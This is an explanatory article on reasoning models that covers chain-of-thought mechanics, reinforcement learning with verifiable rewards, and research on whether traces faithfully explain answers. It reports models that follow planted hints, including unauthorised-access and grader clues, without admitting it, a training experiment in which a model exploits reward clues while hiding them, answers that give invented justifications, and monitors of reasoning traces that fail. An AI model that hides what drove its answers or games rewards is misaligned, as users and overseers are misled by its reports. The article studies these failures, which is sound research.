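# Reasoning models: whether their written reasoning explains their answers, what it costs, and whether it amounts to intelligence

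## What is a reasoning model, and what does it write before it answers?

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out intermediate steps before it answers. Language models are the neural networks behind chat products such as ChatGPT and Claude, and they work by continuing the text they are given. An ordinary language model starts its reply to a mathematics problem at once, while a reasoning model first writes a working text, sometimes thousands of words long, in which it sets up the problem, tries an approach, checks a result and perhaps starts again. Researchers call this text the chain of thought or the trace, and it is usually labelled "thinking" in product menus.

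Reasoning models became widely known with OpenAI's o1 in September 2024 and are now common. Of the 21 open models for text, images and video that *S1Arena-MM* (2026) compared, 13 have an official thinking mode. A reasoning trace reads much like a person working through a problem, so many people take it as both an explanation of the answer and a sign of intelligence.

### One token per pass

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, each a word or part of a word. One run of the network from input to output, called a forward pass, produces one token. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, give a formal account of this for the transformer, the design behind nearly all large language models. The network turns every input token into a list of numbers and sends these lists through a fixed stack of layers. In each layer,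 a mechanism called attention lets every position draw on the positions before it, and a second component then transforms each position separately. From the numbers at the last position, the network computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the network again on the longer text:

$$x_{n+1} = \mathrm{TF}(x_1,\dots,x_n), \qquad x_{n+2} = \mathrm{TF}(x_1,\dots,x_n,x_{n+1})$$

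Here $\mathrm{TF}$ is one forward pass together with the pick, and $x_1,\dots,x_n$ are the tokens of the question. Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026) point out in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* that the computation inside a pass is deterministic, but the software commonly picks the token at random from the likelier candidates, so one question can lead to many different traces. The numbers inside the network during a pass are its internal state. They are not text, and users never see them.

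A language model uses the same number of layers in every pass, so one that has to answer in a single pass cannot spend more computation on a hard problem than on an easy one. *Show Your Work* (Nye, Andreassen and colleagues, 2021) gives this as one reason language models did badly at arithmetic. Writing out steps gets around the limit because the model makes more passes before it answers.

Suppose a teacher has 4 boxes of 12 pencils, gives away 15 pencils and divides the rest equally among 3 classes. How many does each class get? To answer at once, the model has to produce "11" in the first pass after the question (taking "11" to be a single token). The multiplication, the subtraction and the division must all happen inside one trip through the layers, unless the network has some shortcut to the result. Now let the model write steps:

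4 × 12 = 48. 48 − 15 = 33. 33 ÷ 3 = 11.

The pass that writes "48" only has to multiply. The 48 then becomes part of the input, so the pass that writes "33" can subtract 15 from it. Merrill and Sabharwal, in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023), describe each intermediate token as a kind of recurrent state, meaning a result carried from one pass to the next.

*Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) reports a model's answers to a word problem about a cafeteria that has 23 apples, uses 20 and buys 6 more. When the model answered directly, it gave 27. When it wrote out the steps, it computed 23 − 20 = 3, then 3 + 6 = 9, which is correct.

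Later passes draw on the text written so far and, through attention, on the internal states at earlier positions. But a state from one layer can feed only the layers above it, so a result at the top layer can get back to the bottom only through the chosen token. The network does not have to use the 48 once it is written. It might already have had 11 in its internal state before it wrote the first step, and only experiments can show whether that happens.

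Li and colleagues proved that a transformer without a trace can carry out no more operations in sequence than it has layers, while one that writes $T$ steps can carry out as many as $T$. Without a trace, a transformer with a fixed number of layers and constant numerical precision can solve only problems in a class called $\mathsf{AC}^0$, which simple circuits of fixed depth can handle. With $T$ steps, it can solve anything that a Boolean circuit of $T$ gates can solve, provided that its lists of numbers grow slowly (logarithmically) with the length of the input. The team also trained small transformers on four tasks, three of which, such as squaring a number repeatedly, probably cannot be done in parallel. On those three, models without steps needed very many layers or failed, while models with steps needed only a few layers.

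Which problems a transformer can solve also depends on how many steps it writes. In the results that Kolaitis and Sengupta collect, a transformer stays in its original complexity class if the number of steps grows only with the logarithm of the input length. If the number grows polynomially, an idealised transformer can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time.

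These results concern what a network could compute with suitable weights, and Kolaitis and Sengupta list the link to real trained models as an open problem. In the proofs, the tokens record the state and memory of a simulated machine. The simulation can work even if a person would not accept that record as an explanation.

### From scratchpads to o1

Nye and colleagues called these written steps a scratchpad. They trained models on sums with the working written out column by column. For 29 + 57, the steps are 9 + 7 = 16, write 6 and carry 1, then 2 + 5 + 1 = 8. After training on numbers of up to eight digits, these models could also add nine- and ten-digit numbers, and larger models did better. Models trained without the working failed completely on the longer sums. On a harder task, working out the value of a polynomial, a model shown four examples got 8.8% right when it answered directly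 and 20.1% with a scratchpad. But when the team trained a model on only 374 short programming tasks and had it predict each program's output, using a scratchpad lowered its accuracy from 10% to 5%.

In 2022, Wei and colleagues got large models to write out steps without special training by putting eight worked examples in the prompt. This more than doubled the success rate of the largest GPT and PaLM models on GSM8K, a set of mathematics word problems. Models with far fewer than 100 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) gained nothing and wrote fluent but illogical steps.

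To test whether the words helped or just the additional passes through the model, the team had models write a row of dots in place of the steps. Accuracy was about the same as with no steps, which suggests that the words helped. However, Li and colleagues cite later experiments in which worked examples with wrong steps also improved the answers, and they suspect that the form of the steps matters at least as much as their content.

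OpenAI trained o1 to reason step by step without being prompted to. In *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models*, the software developer Simon Willison called o1 a specialised extension of the "think step by step" prompts that people had been using since 2022. According to OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), o1 solved 74% of the problems on the 2024 AIME, a competition exam for strong American high-school students, while the company's earlier model GPT-4o solved 12%. Accuracy rose with the amount of reinforcement learning and with test-time compute, the computation a model uses while it answers. A model can use more test-time compute by writing a longer trace or by making repeated attempts. When OpenAI took the most common answer among 64 attempts, o1 reached 83%.

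### How reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards works

OpenAI described its method only in outline. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published a full recipe in *DeepSeek-R1*. The general approach is now called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), and its simplest version produced the model DeepSeek-R1-Zero.

DeepSeek started from a base model that had learned to continue text, and did not train it further on human-written solutions. It used a short template to instruct the model to put its reasoning between one pair of markers and its answer between another. For each question, the model wrote 16 attempts, each up to 32,768 tokens long at first and up to twice that later. A program then scored each attempt, comparing the final answer with the known one for mathematics and running the code on test cases for programming. The model also received a reward of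 equal weight for using the markers properly.

The next step compares the attempts with one another. If $r_i$ is the score of attempt $i$, its "advantage" is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}$$

where std is the standard deviation, a measure of spread. Say that all 16 attempts use the markers correctly and 4 of them reach the right answer. Leaving aside the marker reward, which is the same for all, the mean score is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43. Each successful attempt gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each failed one about −0.58. Training then adjusts the network to make the successful texts more likely and the failed ones less likely, within limits that keep any one update small. If all 16 attempts succeed or all fail, no attempt has an advantage over the others and the question gives the training nothing to work with.

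The advantage applies to the whole attempt, so training reinforces a muddled detour in a successful trace as much as the step that solved the problem.

DeepSeek ran 10,400 rounds of this training with 32 questions in each, which took a lot of sampling and therefore electricity. R1-Zero's score on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its traces also grew longer, although DeepSeek did not reward length, and at one point in training they suddenly began to use the word "wait" much more often. DeepSeek calls this an "aha moment". A less dramatic explanation, which fits the method equally well, is that texts that stopped and redid a calculation ended in the right answer more often, so training made such texts more likely.

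In this basic scheme the reward depends only on the final answer and the markers, not on whether the trace describes the computation that produced the answer. DeepSeek deliberately left the reasoning unconstrained because it suspected that human patterns of reasoning would hold the model back. The training does favour traces that help the model reach right answers. Such traces may well be accurate too, as the 48 in the pencil sum would be if the later passes used it, but their accuracy would be a by-product of rewarding right answers.

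R1-Zero's reasoning traces were hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. For the finished model, DeepSeek-R1, the company therefore added training on several thousand examples of conversational reasoning and a reward for the share of words in the intended language. That reward slightly lowered performance and made the traces easier to read, though not necessarily more faithful to the model's computation. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, describes the later stages as a round of ordinary training on about 800,000 selected samples, followed by more reinforcement learning in which a model of human preferences scored the answers to general requests.

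### Thinking as a setting

At first, o1 and its rivals were separate products from ordinary chat models. In February 2025, Anthropic announced what it called the first hybrid reasoning model on the market, a single model that could answer directly or write a trace first (*Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Code*, 2025). Developers could cap the trace at any length up to 128,000 tokens.

The switch can be simple. Alibaba's Qwen3 models, released in the same year, learned from examples with and without traces, according to the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025). *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* (2026) explains that the software turns thinking off by writing an empty trace at the start of the model's reply. The same network then continues from a text in which the reasoning already appears to be over. A cap on length can work in a similar way. *S1Arena-MM* cut traces off after a set number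 of tokens, added the marker that ends a trace and had the model answer from what it had written so far.

More thinking often helps a great deal. *Sanzaru* (2026) is a benchmark in which teams of models with unequal information have to work out how to communicate. On the same 216 episodes, teams of Qwen-3.8-Flash succeeded 20.4% of the time with thinking off, 30.6% with traces of up to 4,096 tokens and 59.7% with no cap. Fewer teams ran out of time with the capped traces than with thinking off, but wrong actions rose from 97 to 109.

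Some newer models choose whether to write a trace. Anthropic's *Adaptive thinking* describes a mode in which Claude writes one for nearly every request at the default effort level but may skip it for simple requests at lower levels. AWS's *Adaptive thinking*, the guide to the same models on Amazon's cloud service, lists four models, including Claude Fable 5.1, on which thinking cannot be turned off entirely.

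### Trace, summary and answer

A user of such a product may see up to three texts that are easy to confuse. The trace is the full working text, which the network reads back token by token as it continues writing. The final answer comes after the trace. Some products hide the trace and show a summary instead, and for o1 a model wrote that summary.

In the trace for the pencil problem, the model might multiply 4 by 12, get 46, and then correct it to 48. The summary might say only that the model found the total, subtracted 15 and divided by 3 to get 11, so its reader would never learn of the slip. A summary can therefore misdescribe the trace even when the trace is faithful, meaning that it truly represents what produced the answer. The summary can also be much shorter than the trace, and AWS's *Extended thinking* warns developers that for Claude 4 models the limit on thinking applies to the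 full trace, not to the summary they receive.

### Two claims about the trace

The first claim is that the trace shows how the model reached its answer. In 2022, Wei and colleagues called the chain of thought "an interpretable window into the behavior of the model", but added that fully describing the computations behind an answer remained an open question. OpenAI went further with o1 and wrote that a hidden trace, if faithful and legible, would let its staff "read the mind" of the model, for instance to spot attempts at manipulating a user. RLVR in its basic form does not ensure that the trace is faithful or legible.

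The second claim is that a model that can produce such a trace is intelligent. *DeepSeek-R1* opens by calling reasoning "the cornerstone of human intelligence" and later credits its models with reflection and verification. OpenAI reported that o1 scored higher than people with doctorates on a set of hard science questions. The company added that this did not make o1 more capable than a PhD "in all respects", only better at some problems that a PhD should be able to solve.

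Either claim could be true without the other. A model might solve hard problems by sound methods while its written reasoning misdescribes them. The written reasoning might also accurately describe a procedure that amounts to recalling a solution from the training data.

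## What would make the written steps an explanation?

People who call a trace an explanation may mean that it is readable, convincing, faithful, or complete. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, complained that researchers conflated several of these. In their terms, an explanation is plausible if it convinces people and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its answer. A complete explanation also includes everything that made a relevant difference to the answer.

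The distinction between plausible and faithful explanations matters most when someone acts on them. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a judge who reads a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, and its supposed reasons. If the reasons are plausible but unfaithful, the judge may rely on considerations that played no part in the prediction.

Reading a trace closely cannot settle whether it is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that if people already knew how the model had reached its answer, they would not need the explanation. Checking whether people make better decisions with the explanation cannot settle it either. Suppose a system highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the model when the highlights looked sensible, and they would make better decisions, though the highlights would have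 nothing to do with how the model decided.

Suppose the prompt for the pencil problem also includes an answer key that gives 11. The model copies the 11 and writes 4 × 12 = 48, 48 − 15 = 33, 33 ÷ 3 = 11. Every line is valid and the trace proves that 11 is right, but the trace is unfaithful because the model took its answer from the key.

Now suppose there is no key. The model writes 4 × 12 = 45, 45 − 15 = 30, 30 ÷ 3 = 10, and each pass actually uses the number before it. The trace is faithful, although the answer is wrong. An engineer trying to fix the model would learn more from this trace than from the valid trace.

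A trace can also be accurate but incomplete. The model might calculate 48, 33 and 11 as written, but not mention that it skipped a check because the key agreed with the result. Jacovi and Goldberg expect every explanation to lose some information, since it only approximates the process it describes. They call strictly faithful explanation a "unicorn" and want researchers to measure how faithful an explanation is for a given model, task or kind of question.

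### Three views of the trace

Many researchers treat the trace as a report of the model's reasoning. Wei and colleagues' phrase "interpretable window" and DeepSeek's "aha moment" both suggest this view. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2025) estimated how common it is. Of 1,000 recent papers that used chains of thought, 244 also presented them as a way to make a model interpretable, including 16 of the 42 papers on medical AI.

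*The case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated*, a 2024 blog post by the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, makes a good argument for this view ("CoT" stands for chain of thought). A calculation that needs more successive steps than the network can do in one pass has to continue through the tokens. Language models are very good at human language, and people use language to think through hard questions. The post argues that a model has every incentive to reason in ordinary words unless training pushes it to hide its reasoning. The argument is weaker for whatever the network can work out within one pass, because none of that has to appear in the text.

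Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025), in *State over Tokens*, see the trace as a working surface. They ask the reader to imagine solving a problem on a whiteboard while losing all memory every ten seconds. In each interval you can read the board and add one word. You would write down intermediate results, perhaps in a private shorthand, and do other calculations in your head without recording them. A visitor could easily misread the board, even though you needed what was on it. (The network does store internal states from earlier passes, but it could recompute them from the tokens.)

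They also describe a program that computes the Catalan numbers, a sequence that comes up in counting problems. The rule is

$$C_n = \sum_{i=0}^{n-1} C_i\,C_{n-1-i}, \qquad C_0 = 1$$

The program adds each number to a list and reads the list to work out the next one. Once it has 1, 1, 2, 5 and 14, it computes 1×14 + 1×5 + 2×2 + 5×1 + 14×1 = 42. It needs all five numbers to get 42, but a reader who saw only the list could only guess the rule. Another version could add 10 to each number it writes and subtract 10 whenever it reads one. Its list would be 11, 11, 12, 15, 24, 52, which is just as useful to the program but misleading to anyone else.

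These examples show that a trace can help produce an answer without describing how the model reached it, but they do not show that language models use private codes. Levy and colleagues accept that a model trained on vast amounts of ordinary text may tend to use words in their ordinary sense, and they leave the question open. They rely on other people's experiments for their claim that real traces are unfaithful.

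METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, also sees the trace as a tool, but is more hopeful about what people can learn from it. In *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025), METR argues that a trace can reveal a good deal about a model without being a full account of its reasoning. If a model can't plan something complicated without writing, a reader has a chance of spotting the plan.

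Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!*, treat the human-sounding wording as a by-product of training. They accept that intermediate tokens improve answers but deny that users can rely on the words' ordinary meaning to understand how. Language models learn from text in which people write "hmm" and "wait a minute", so they may reproduce these phrases without the thoughts behind them. Reinforcement learning that rewards only the final answer does not correct this. The paper also cites experiments in which models trained on traces from other problems still did well.

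They suggest, as a speculation, that a trace is an addition to the prompt that the model has learned to write for itself. If $T$ is the task and $PA$ the added text, all that matters is that

$$P(\text{the model solves } T \text{ given } T + PA) > P(\text{the model solves } T \text{ given } T)$$

Nothing in this condition requires $PA$ to make sense to a person.

Kambhampati and colleagues are especially critical of the "aha moment". A person who says "aha" has usually just realised something, but they argue that the model has no comparable internal state and that its next pass differs from the last only by one extra token. This is a good reason not to take "aha" as proof of an insight, but the pass that wrote it could still have detected an error in the earlier text. Researchers would have to examine the model's internal state to find out.

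### The argument that a trace is not an explanation

Barez and colleagues conclude that a trace alone is not enough to make a model interpretable, but they still consider traces useful for communication and debugging.

They argue that people should rely on a trace as an explanation only if its steps are sound, the answer depends on them, and they disclose all the relevant causes. One can test for dependence by replacing a step with its opposite. If the model gives the same answer, the step was irrelevant. The paper calls a trace faithful only if it meets all three requirements, so the trace that begins 4 × 12 = 45 would not qualify. Jacovi and Goldberg do not require correctness, since people need explanations of a model's wrong answers as much as its right ones.

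The next premise is that real traces often fall short of this standard. Models follow hints in the prompt without mentioning them, and they correct mistakes without saying so. In one of the paper's examples, a model gives a triangle's hypotenuse as 16 and later uses the correct value, 13. Anyone who followed the written steps would get a different result, so the model must have done some of the work outside them.

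Barez and colleagues then argue that the design of the transformer makes such failures likely. Given 24 ÷ 3, a network might retrieve the answer from memory, match 24 to the eight times table and compute the division, all in parallel. Written steps come one after another and can describe at most one of these routes. If one route fails, another can take over, which would explain why removing a step often leaves the answer unchanged. This is their least secure premise, since they say the evidence is still emerging and comes mainly from smaller models.

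The last premise is that readers tend to trust a trace that sounds right. Suppose a self-driving car detects a cyclist but misclassifies the cyclist as a static sign, while its trace lists no obstacles. Engineers who believe the trace will look for the wrong fault. Barez and colleagues therefore want people to verify that the written steps influenced the answer before relying on them.

### The reply

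Nostalgebraist's post challenges the kind of reasoning used in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, a later paper that cites the post. Nobody fully knows how a language model arrives at an answer, so researchers cannot compare a trace with the real process. According to the post, they instead run an easier test of whether the answer depends on anything besides the trace.

A faithful trace can fail that test. If a question is easy, the model may compute the answer in one pass before writing the trace, and the trace and the final answer may both reflect that computation. An unfaithful trace can also pass the test if its wording encodes information that the model uses but readers don't notice.

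The post illustrates the problem with a thought experiment. An experimenter asks you which language people mostly speak in Paris, then takes control of your voice. You hear yourself say that Paris is in France and that everyone in France speaks Italian. The experimenter gives you your voice back just before you name the language spoken in Paris. If you say "French", you have told the truth, but by the experimenter's standard you are unfaithful because your answer does not follow from "your" reasoning. Researchers create a similar situation when they edit a model's reasoning trace.

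The main point of the reply is that no explanation of finite length can list every influence on a complicated decision. People do not know all the influences on their own decisions, and they would need an enormous number of words to write down even those they know. We accept their explanations anyway, so the post asks why language models should have to do better. (The author later retracted the post's description of one experiment, but kept the overall conclusion.)

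According to this reply, a trace can be worth reading even though it leaves things out. Barez and colleagues can agree that no text lists everything, because they do not require a trace to match the internal computation one-to-one. But they would say that the allowances people make for one another are not good enough in medicine or law.

The remaining dispute is over which omissions matter. In the pencil example, the answer key determined the answer, rather than being one of a thousand small influences on it. People do not forgive that sort of omission in each other, either. If a judge takes a bribe and cites only precedents in the ruling, the ruling is misleading even if the precedents are good.

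Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object to a different step in the argument, the inference that a trace is unfaithful because it omits an influence. They took traces that failed to mention a hint the model had followed and replaced each with three dots. In many settings the answer changed in more than 20% of cases, and for one small model the figure reached 60%. They conclude that such traces may be incomplete rather than unfaithful.

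The experiment shows that those traces contributed to the answers, but not that they described the computation accurately, since the list of Catalan numbers would pass the same test. Other tests rest on different assumptions and can give conflicting results, which is why the 2026 thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* still calls faithfulness an "open validation problem".

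### Steps the model needs and steps it does not

Both sides' examples include many questions that a model could answer at once, such as the language of Paris or 24 ÷ 3. If the model writes steps for such a question, its answer does not have to depend on them, and they may or may not be accurate. But if a calculation is too long for one pass, the model cannot reliably reach the answer without writing something that later passes can use. Barez and colleagues discuss this possibility as one alternative to their own view, and note that it would mean judging faithfulness task by task.

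Whether a model needs the steps depends on the model as well as the question. A small model may have to write down 48 and 33 to solve the pencil problem, while a larger one could give the answer, 11, straight away.

METR tested the distinction with 131 clues of varying difficulty. An easy clue might state that a Stanford professor favours a certain answer. In a harder one, a donkey bites 3 inches off a piece of pasta and leaves 8, and the model has to add 4 to the original length to get 15. METR first measured how often each model could work out a clue without writing a trace. If the model almost never could, METR classed the trace as necessary for that clue.

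The team then attached the clues to mathematics problems that the model had got wrong in all ten attempts. The answers were whole numbers rather than multiple-choice options, so lucky guesses were unlikely. A correct answer therefore meant the model had almost certainly used the clue.

METR counted a trace as faithful in a relaxed sense if it mentioned the clue or showed every major step in working it out. Among 21,272 runs in which the model needed a trace to use the clue, the team found only three where the trace plausibly did neither. Under a stricter definition that required the model to acknowledge the clue, the models were not reliably faithful, even on hard clues.

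One of METR's invented examples shows the difference between the two definitions. The clue is "answer is 7 + 8 * 2". The model writes that it saw in a dream that it should multiply 8 by 2, gets 16, adds 7 and answers 23. This reasoning is faithful by the relaxed definition because it includes all the arithmetic, but the dream story could mislead a reader about where the calculation came from.

METR's result also depends on somewhat artificial conditions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet ignored many of the clues more than 85% of the time, so the team wrote what it calls a "rather unnatural" prompt to make models use them. The team also excluded clues that a model could not reliably solve even with a trace.

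Even when a model needs its trace, the useful information may not be in a form that a reader recognises. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) reports that monitors, which read traces to catch misbehaviour, failed on traces that the model demonstrably needed to reach its answer. In those cases, the model cannot have settled on the answer first and written the trace just to justify it.

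## Do models say what influenced their answers?

Researchers can test whether a model says what influenced its answer by adding a possible influence to the prompt themselves. In the hint test, they ask a multiple-choice question and record the answer, then ask it again with a hint, such as a note that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is B. If the model switches to B, they assume that the hint caused the switch and check whether the written reasoning mentions it.

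Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions with and without a clue, and the clue makes it switch to the suggested option on 200 of them. If 50 of those 200 traces mention the clue, the score is 50 ÷ 200 = 25%. The other 800 questions aren't counted, mostly because the model ignored the clue or had already picked the suggested option. The score doesn't measure how easily clues sway the model, since a model that switched only four answers and mentioned the clue in one of those traces would also score 25%.

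### Answers that change by chance

Some of the 200 switches may have nothing to do with the clue, because a model that is unsure can answer C on one run and B on the next. METR gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond, a graduate-level science test, twice without any clue. The model got 52 wrong the first time, and 16 of those right the second time. If the second run had included clues to the right answers, a hint test would have counted all 16 switches as caused by the clues and given the traces a lower score for not mentioning them.

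Researchers can estimate the number of chance switches from the answers that moved to options the clue did not point to. With four options, an answer can switch to the clued one or to either of two others. Say that 60 answers went to those two, about 30 to each. If chance favours no option over another, about 30 of the 200 switches to the clued option were chance as well, and the corrected score is

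$$\frac{50}{200 - 60/2} = \frac{50}{170} \approx 29\%$$

The correction for chance in Anthropic's 2025 study assumes that all options are equally likely. METR objects that a model that has ruled out two options is guessing between the remaining two, so it may land on the clued option by chance more often than the correction allows. Turning off the random choice of tokens does not remove the problem, because any added text can change a guess.

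### From Turpin to Chen

The hint test goes back to *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* by Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023). As Young (2026) recounts in *Lie to Me*, they added biasing features to prompts for BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks. These included features such as an answer attributed to an authority, or worked examples in which the position of the right answer followed a pattern. The features influenced the models' answers, but the models did not mention them in their written reasoning. The study predates o1, and its models wrote out steps because the prompt told them to.

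Two years later, Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic ran the test on the reasoning models Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They used six kinds of clue in the prompts: a professor's opinion, a claim that the model had chosen a particular option before, a visual pattern, made-up metadata containing the answer, a piece of grading code, or an answer obtained through unauthorised access. Some clues pointed to the right answer and some to a wrong one.

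According to Anthropic's own account of the study, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the clues it had used in 25% of cases on average, and DeepSeek-R1 did so in 39%. On the more worrying prompts, such as those about unauthorised access, Claude mentioned them in 41% of cases and R1 in 19%. Traces that left out the clue were substantially longer on average than those that mentioned it, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions.

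Scores were also lower on harder questions. Chance may explain part of this, since a model changes its answer more often when it is unsure, and the correction would not account for guesses between two remaining options.

The team then tested whether training could raise the scores. They expected a model that relied more on its trace to mention clues more often. They gave an early version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet more reinforcement learning on hard mathematics and programming problems, rewarding only the outcome. The scores at first rose by 63% relative to the starting point on one question set and by 41% on another. They then levelled off at 28% on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, and at 20% on GPQA.

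In another experiment, the team put clues to wrong answers in the prompts and rewarded the model for choosing those answers. The model learned to exploit the clues on more than 99% of the prompts, but in more than half of the training set-ups its traces mentioned the exploit less than 2% of the time. In Anthropic's example, a medical question asks which of four things increases cancer risk, and the clue points to fish. The trace gives a long argument for fish and never mentions the clue.

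This result is disturbing for anyone who hopes to catch cheating by reading traces. But the clue gave away the answer, and training repeatedly rewarded the same trick, so the model did not need to write about it. Anthropic acknowledges that its questions were not hard enough to require a trace, and that multiple-choice quizzes with planted clues are unlike real work.

Newer models have replaced Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, so the 25% and 39% figures from early 2025 may not hold for the models people use now.

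### Twelve open models

For *Lie to Me*, Young ran the test on 12 reasoning models with published weights, from nine companies and institutes. The models range from 7 billion to 685 billion parameters. Each answered 498 questions from MMLU and GPQA Diamond, once without a clue and once with each of six clues that pointed to a wrong answer, for 41,832 runs in all.

The clues caused 10,276 switches, excluding those from the visual pattern, which put the target answer first and caused only 186. Another language model, Claude Sonnet 4, judged that 69.7% of the traces acknowledged the clue as a reason for the answer.

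| Clue | What the prompt claims | Answers switched | Traces that acknowledge it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | The model chose this option in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% |
| Professor | A Stanford expert believes this is the answer | 2,034 | 53.9% |
| Metadata | Tags around the question list this as the answer | 1,531 | 69.9% |
| Grader | The automatic grading system expects this option | 2,829 | 77.7% |
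| Stolen key | Someone got this answer by unauthorised access | 3,232 | 79.4% |

The two clues that models acknowledged least often apply social pressure, and the two they acknowledged most often involve breaking rules. Young had expected the metadata and grader clues to be among the least acknowledged, and suggests that safety training may have taught models to comment on rule-breaking.

I wouldn't rely heavily on the exact rates, because Young counted every switch to the clued option as caused by the clue. With the consistency clue, only about 11% of the answers that could have switched did, so chance could account for a large share of those switches. If 3% of answers, or about 180 for each clue, would have switched anyway, the rate for consistency would rise to about 49% and the rate for the stolen key only to about 84%, leaving a smaller but still large gap.

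Which clues score highest also depends on how researchers present them. METR reports that in Anthropic's earlier tests of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the professor clue scored 60% and the grading-code clue 0%, the reverse of Young's order. METR found that the scores were sensitive to small changes in how the clues appeared.

Scores varied just as much between models, from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Model size explained little of this variation. QwQ-32B and OLMo-3.1-32B both have 32 billion parameters, but QwQ scored 56.3% and OLMo 81.0%. In the two families where Young could compare generations, the newer model scored higher.

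DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, nearly twice the 39% that Chen and colleagues had reported. Young gives three possible reasons: the clues in *Lie to Me* were more explicit, the version of R1 available through the online service may have changed, and the judge may have accepted more kinds of acknowledgement. The study can't separate these explanations, so the higher score doesn't show that R1 had become more faithful.

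### Who decides what counts as a mention

*Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026) examined the third reason by applying three methods to the same 10,276 traces. The simplest searched for 38 text patterns, such as "the professor suggested", and found an acknowledgement in 74.4% of the traces. The second also passed the traces without a match to a panel of three language models, which raised the figure to 82.6%. The third used Claude Sonnet 4 alone to judge every trace and found an acknowledgement in 69.7%, the figure reported in *Lie to Me*.

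The professor clue shows how the two methods differ. A typical trace contains the professor's suggestion of B, some chemistry, and a statement that the chemistry also leads to B. The pattern search counts this as an acknowledgement because the trace mentions the professor, but Claude Sonnet 4 does not, because the trace gives the chemistry as the reason for the answer. The patterns and panel counted 97.3% of the traces as acknowledging the clue, compared with 53.9% for Claude Sonnet 4. Only the first method found an acknowledgement in 883 cases, and only the second did in 2.

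Young measured the agreement with Cohen's kappa, which discounts the matches that two judges would reach by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of cases on which the judges agree, and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance, given how often each judge says yes. For the professor clue, the judges agreed on 56.5% of the traces, but chance would have produced about 53.7%. That gives a kappa of 0.06, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. For the grader clue, kappa was 0.42.

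The choice of judge also changes which models look best:

| Model | Patterns and panel | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 97.6% | 89.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 94.7% | 84.9% |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 71.9% | 81.0% |
| Step-3.5-Flash | 96.0% | 75.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 94.8% | 74.8% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 91.2% | 73.1% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 98.9% | 68.3% |
| ERNIE-4.5-21B | 75.1% | 62.8% |
| Nemotron-Nano-9B | 67.4% | 60.9% |
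| OLMo-3-7B | 80.2% | 56.9% |
| QwQ-32B | 66.5% | 56.3% |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 37.1% | 39.7% |

Qwen3.5-27B falls from first place to seventh, while OLMo-3.1-32B climbs from ninth to third.

Young considers both readings defensible, and which one to use depends on the purpose. For someone screening for outside influence, any mention of the professor is useful. The trace is still misleading as an explanation, because the model had given a different answer before the prompt mentioned the professor. I think the stricter standard is closer to what people mean when they ask why a model answered as it did. But Claude Sonnet 4 is given only the text, so it cannot determine whether the chemistry affected the answer.

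Nobody checked these verdicts against human judgements. Zaman and Srivastava did check the smaller language model that judged their own hint tests, and it agreed with their labels 80% of the time. But most traces did not mention the clue, so a judge could agree with the labels often by almost never reporting a mention. When this judge reported a mention, it was right only 36% of the time, and it found only 31% of the real mentions.

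### In the trace but not in the answer

Many users see only the final answer. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young (2026) compared the trace and the answer in 10,506 cases where the same 12 models had followed a misleading clue. Young searched each text for keywords such as "professor" or "unauthorized". The keywords appeared only in the trace in 55.4% of cases, in both texts in 32.4%, in neither text in 11.8%, and only in the answer in 0.5%.

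In one case, Step-3.5-Flash worked through an anatomy question and reached the correct option, A. It then noted in its trace that the answer key listed C and settled on C. The user would have seen only the letter "C".

In a worse case, DeepSeek-R1 answered a question about diabetic patients with catheters. Its trace contained a good reason for option B, but the clue pointed to D. In its answer, the model defended D with an argument about diluted urine that appeared nowhere in the trace, so a user would have read a medical explanation that the model produced only after it had settled on D.

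The models differed widely. The clue appeared in the trace but not the answer in 94.7% of Step-3.5-Flash's cases, compared with 19.6% of Qwen3.5-27B's. None of GPT-OSS-120B's 819 answers contained a keyword, although 93.0% of its traces did.

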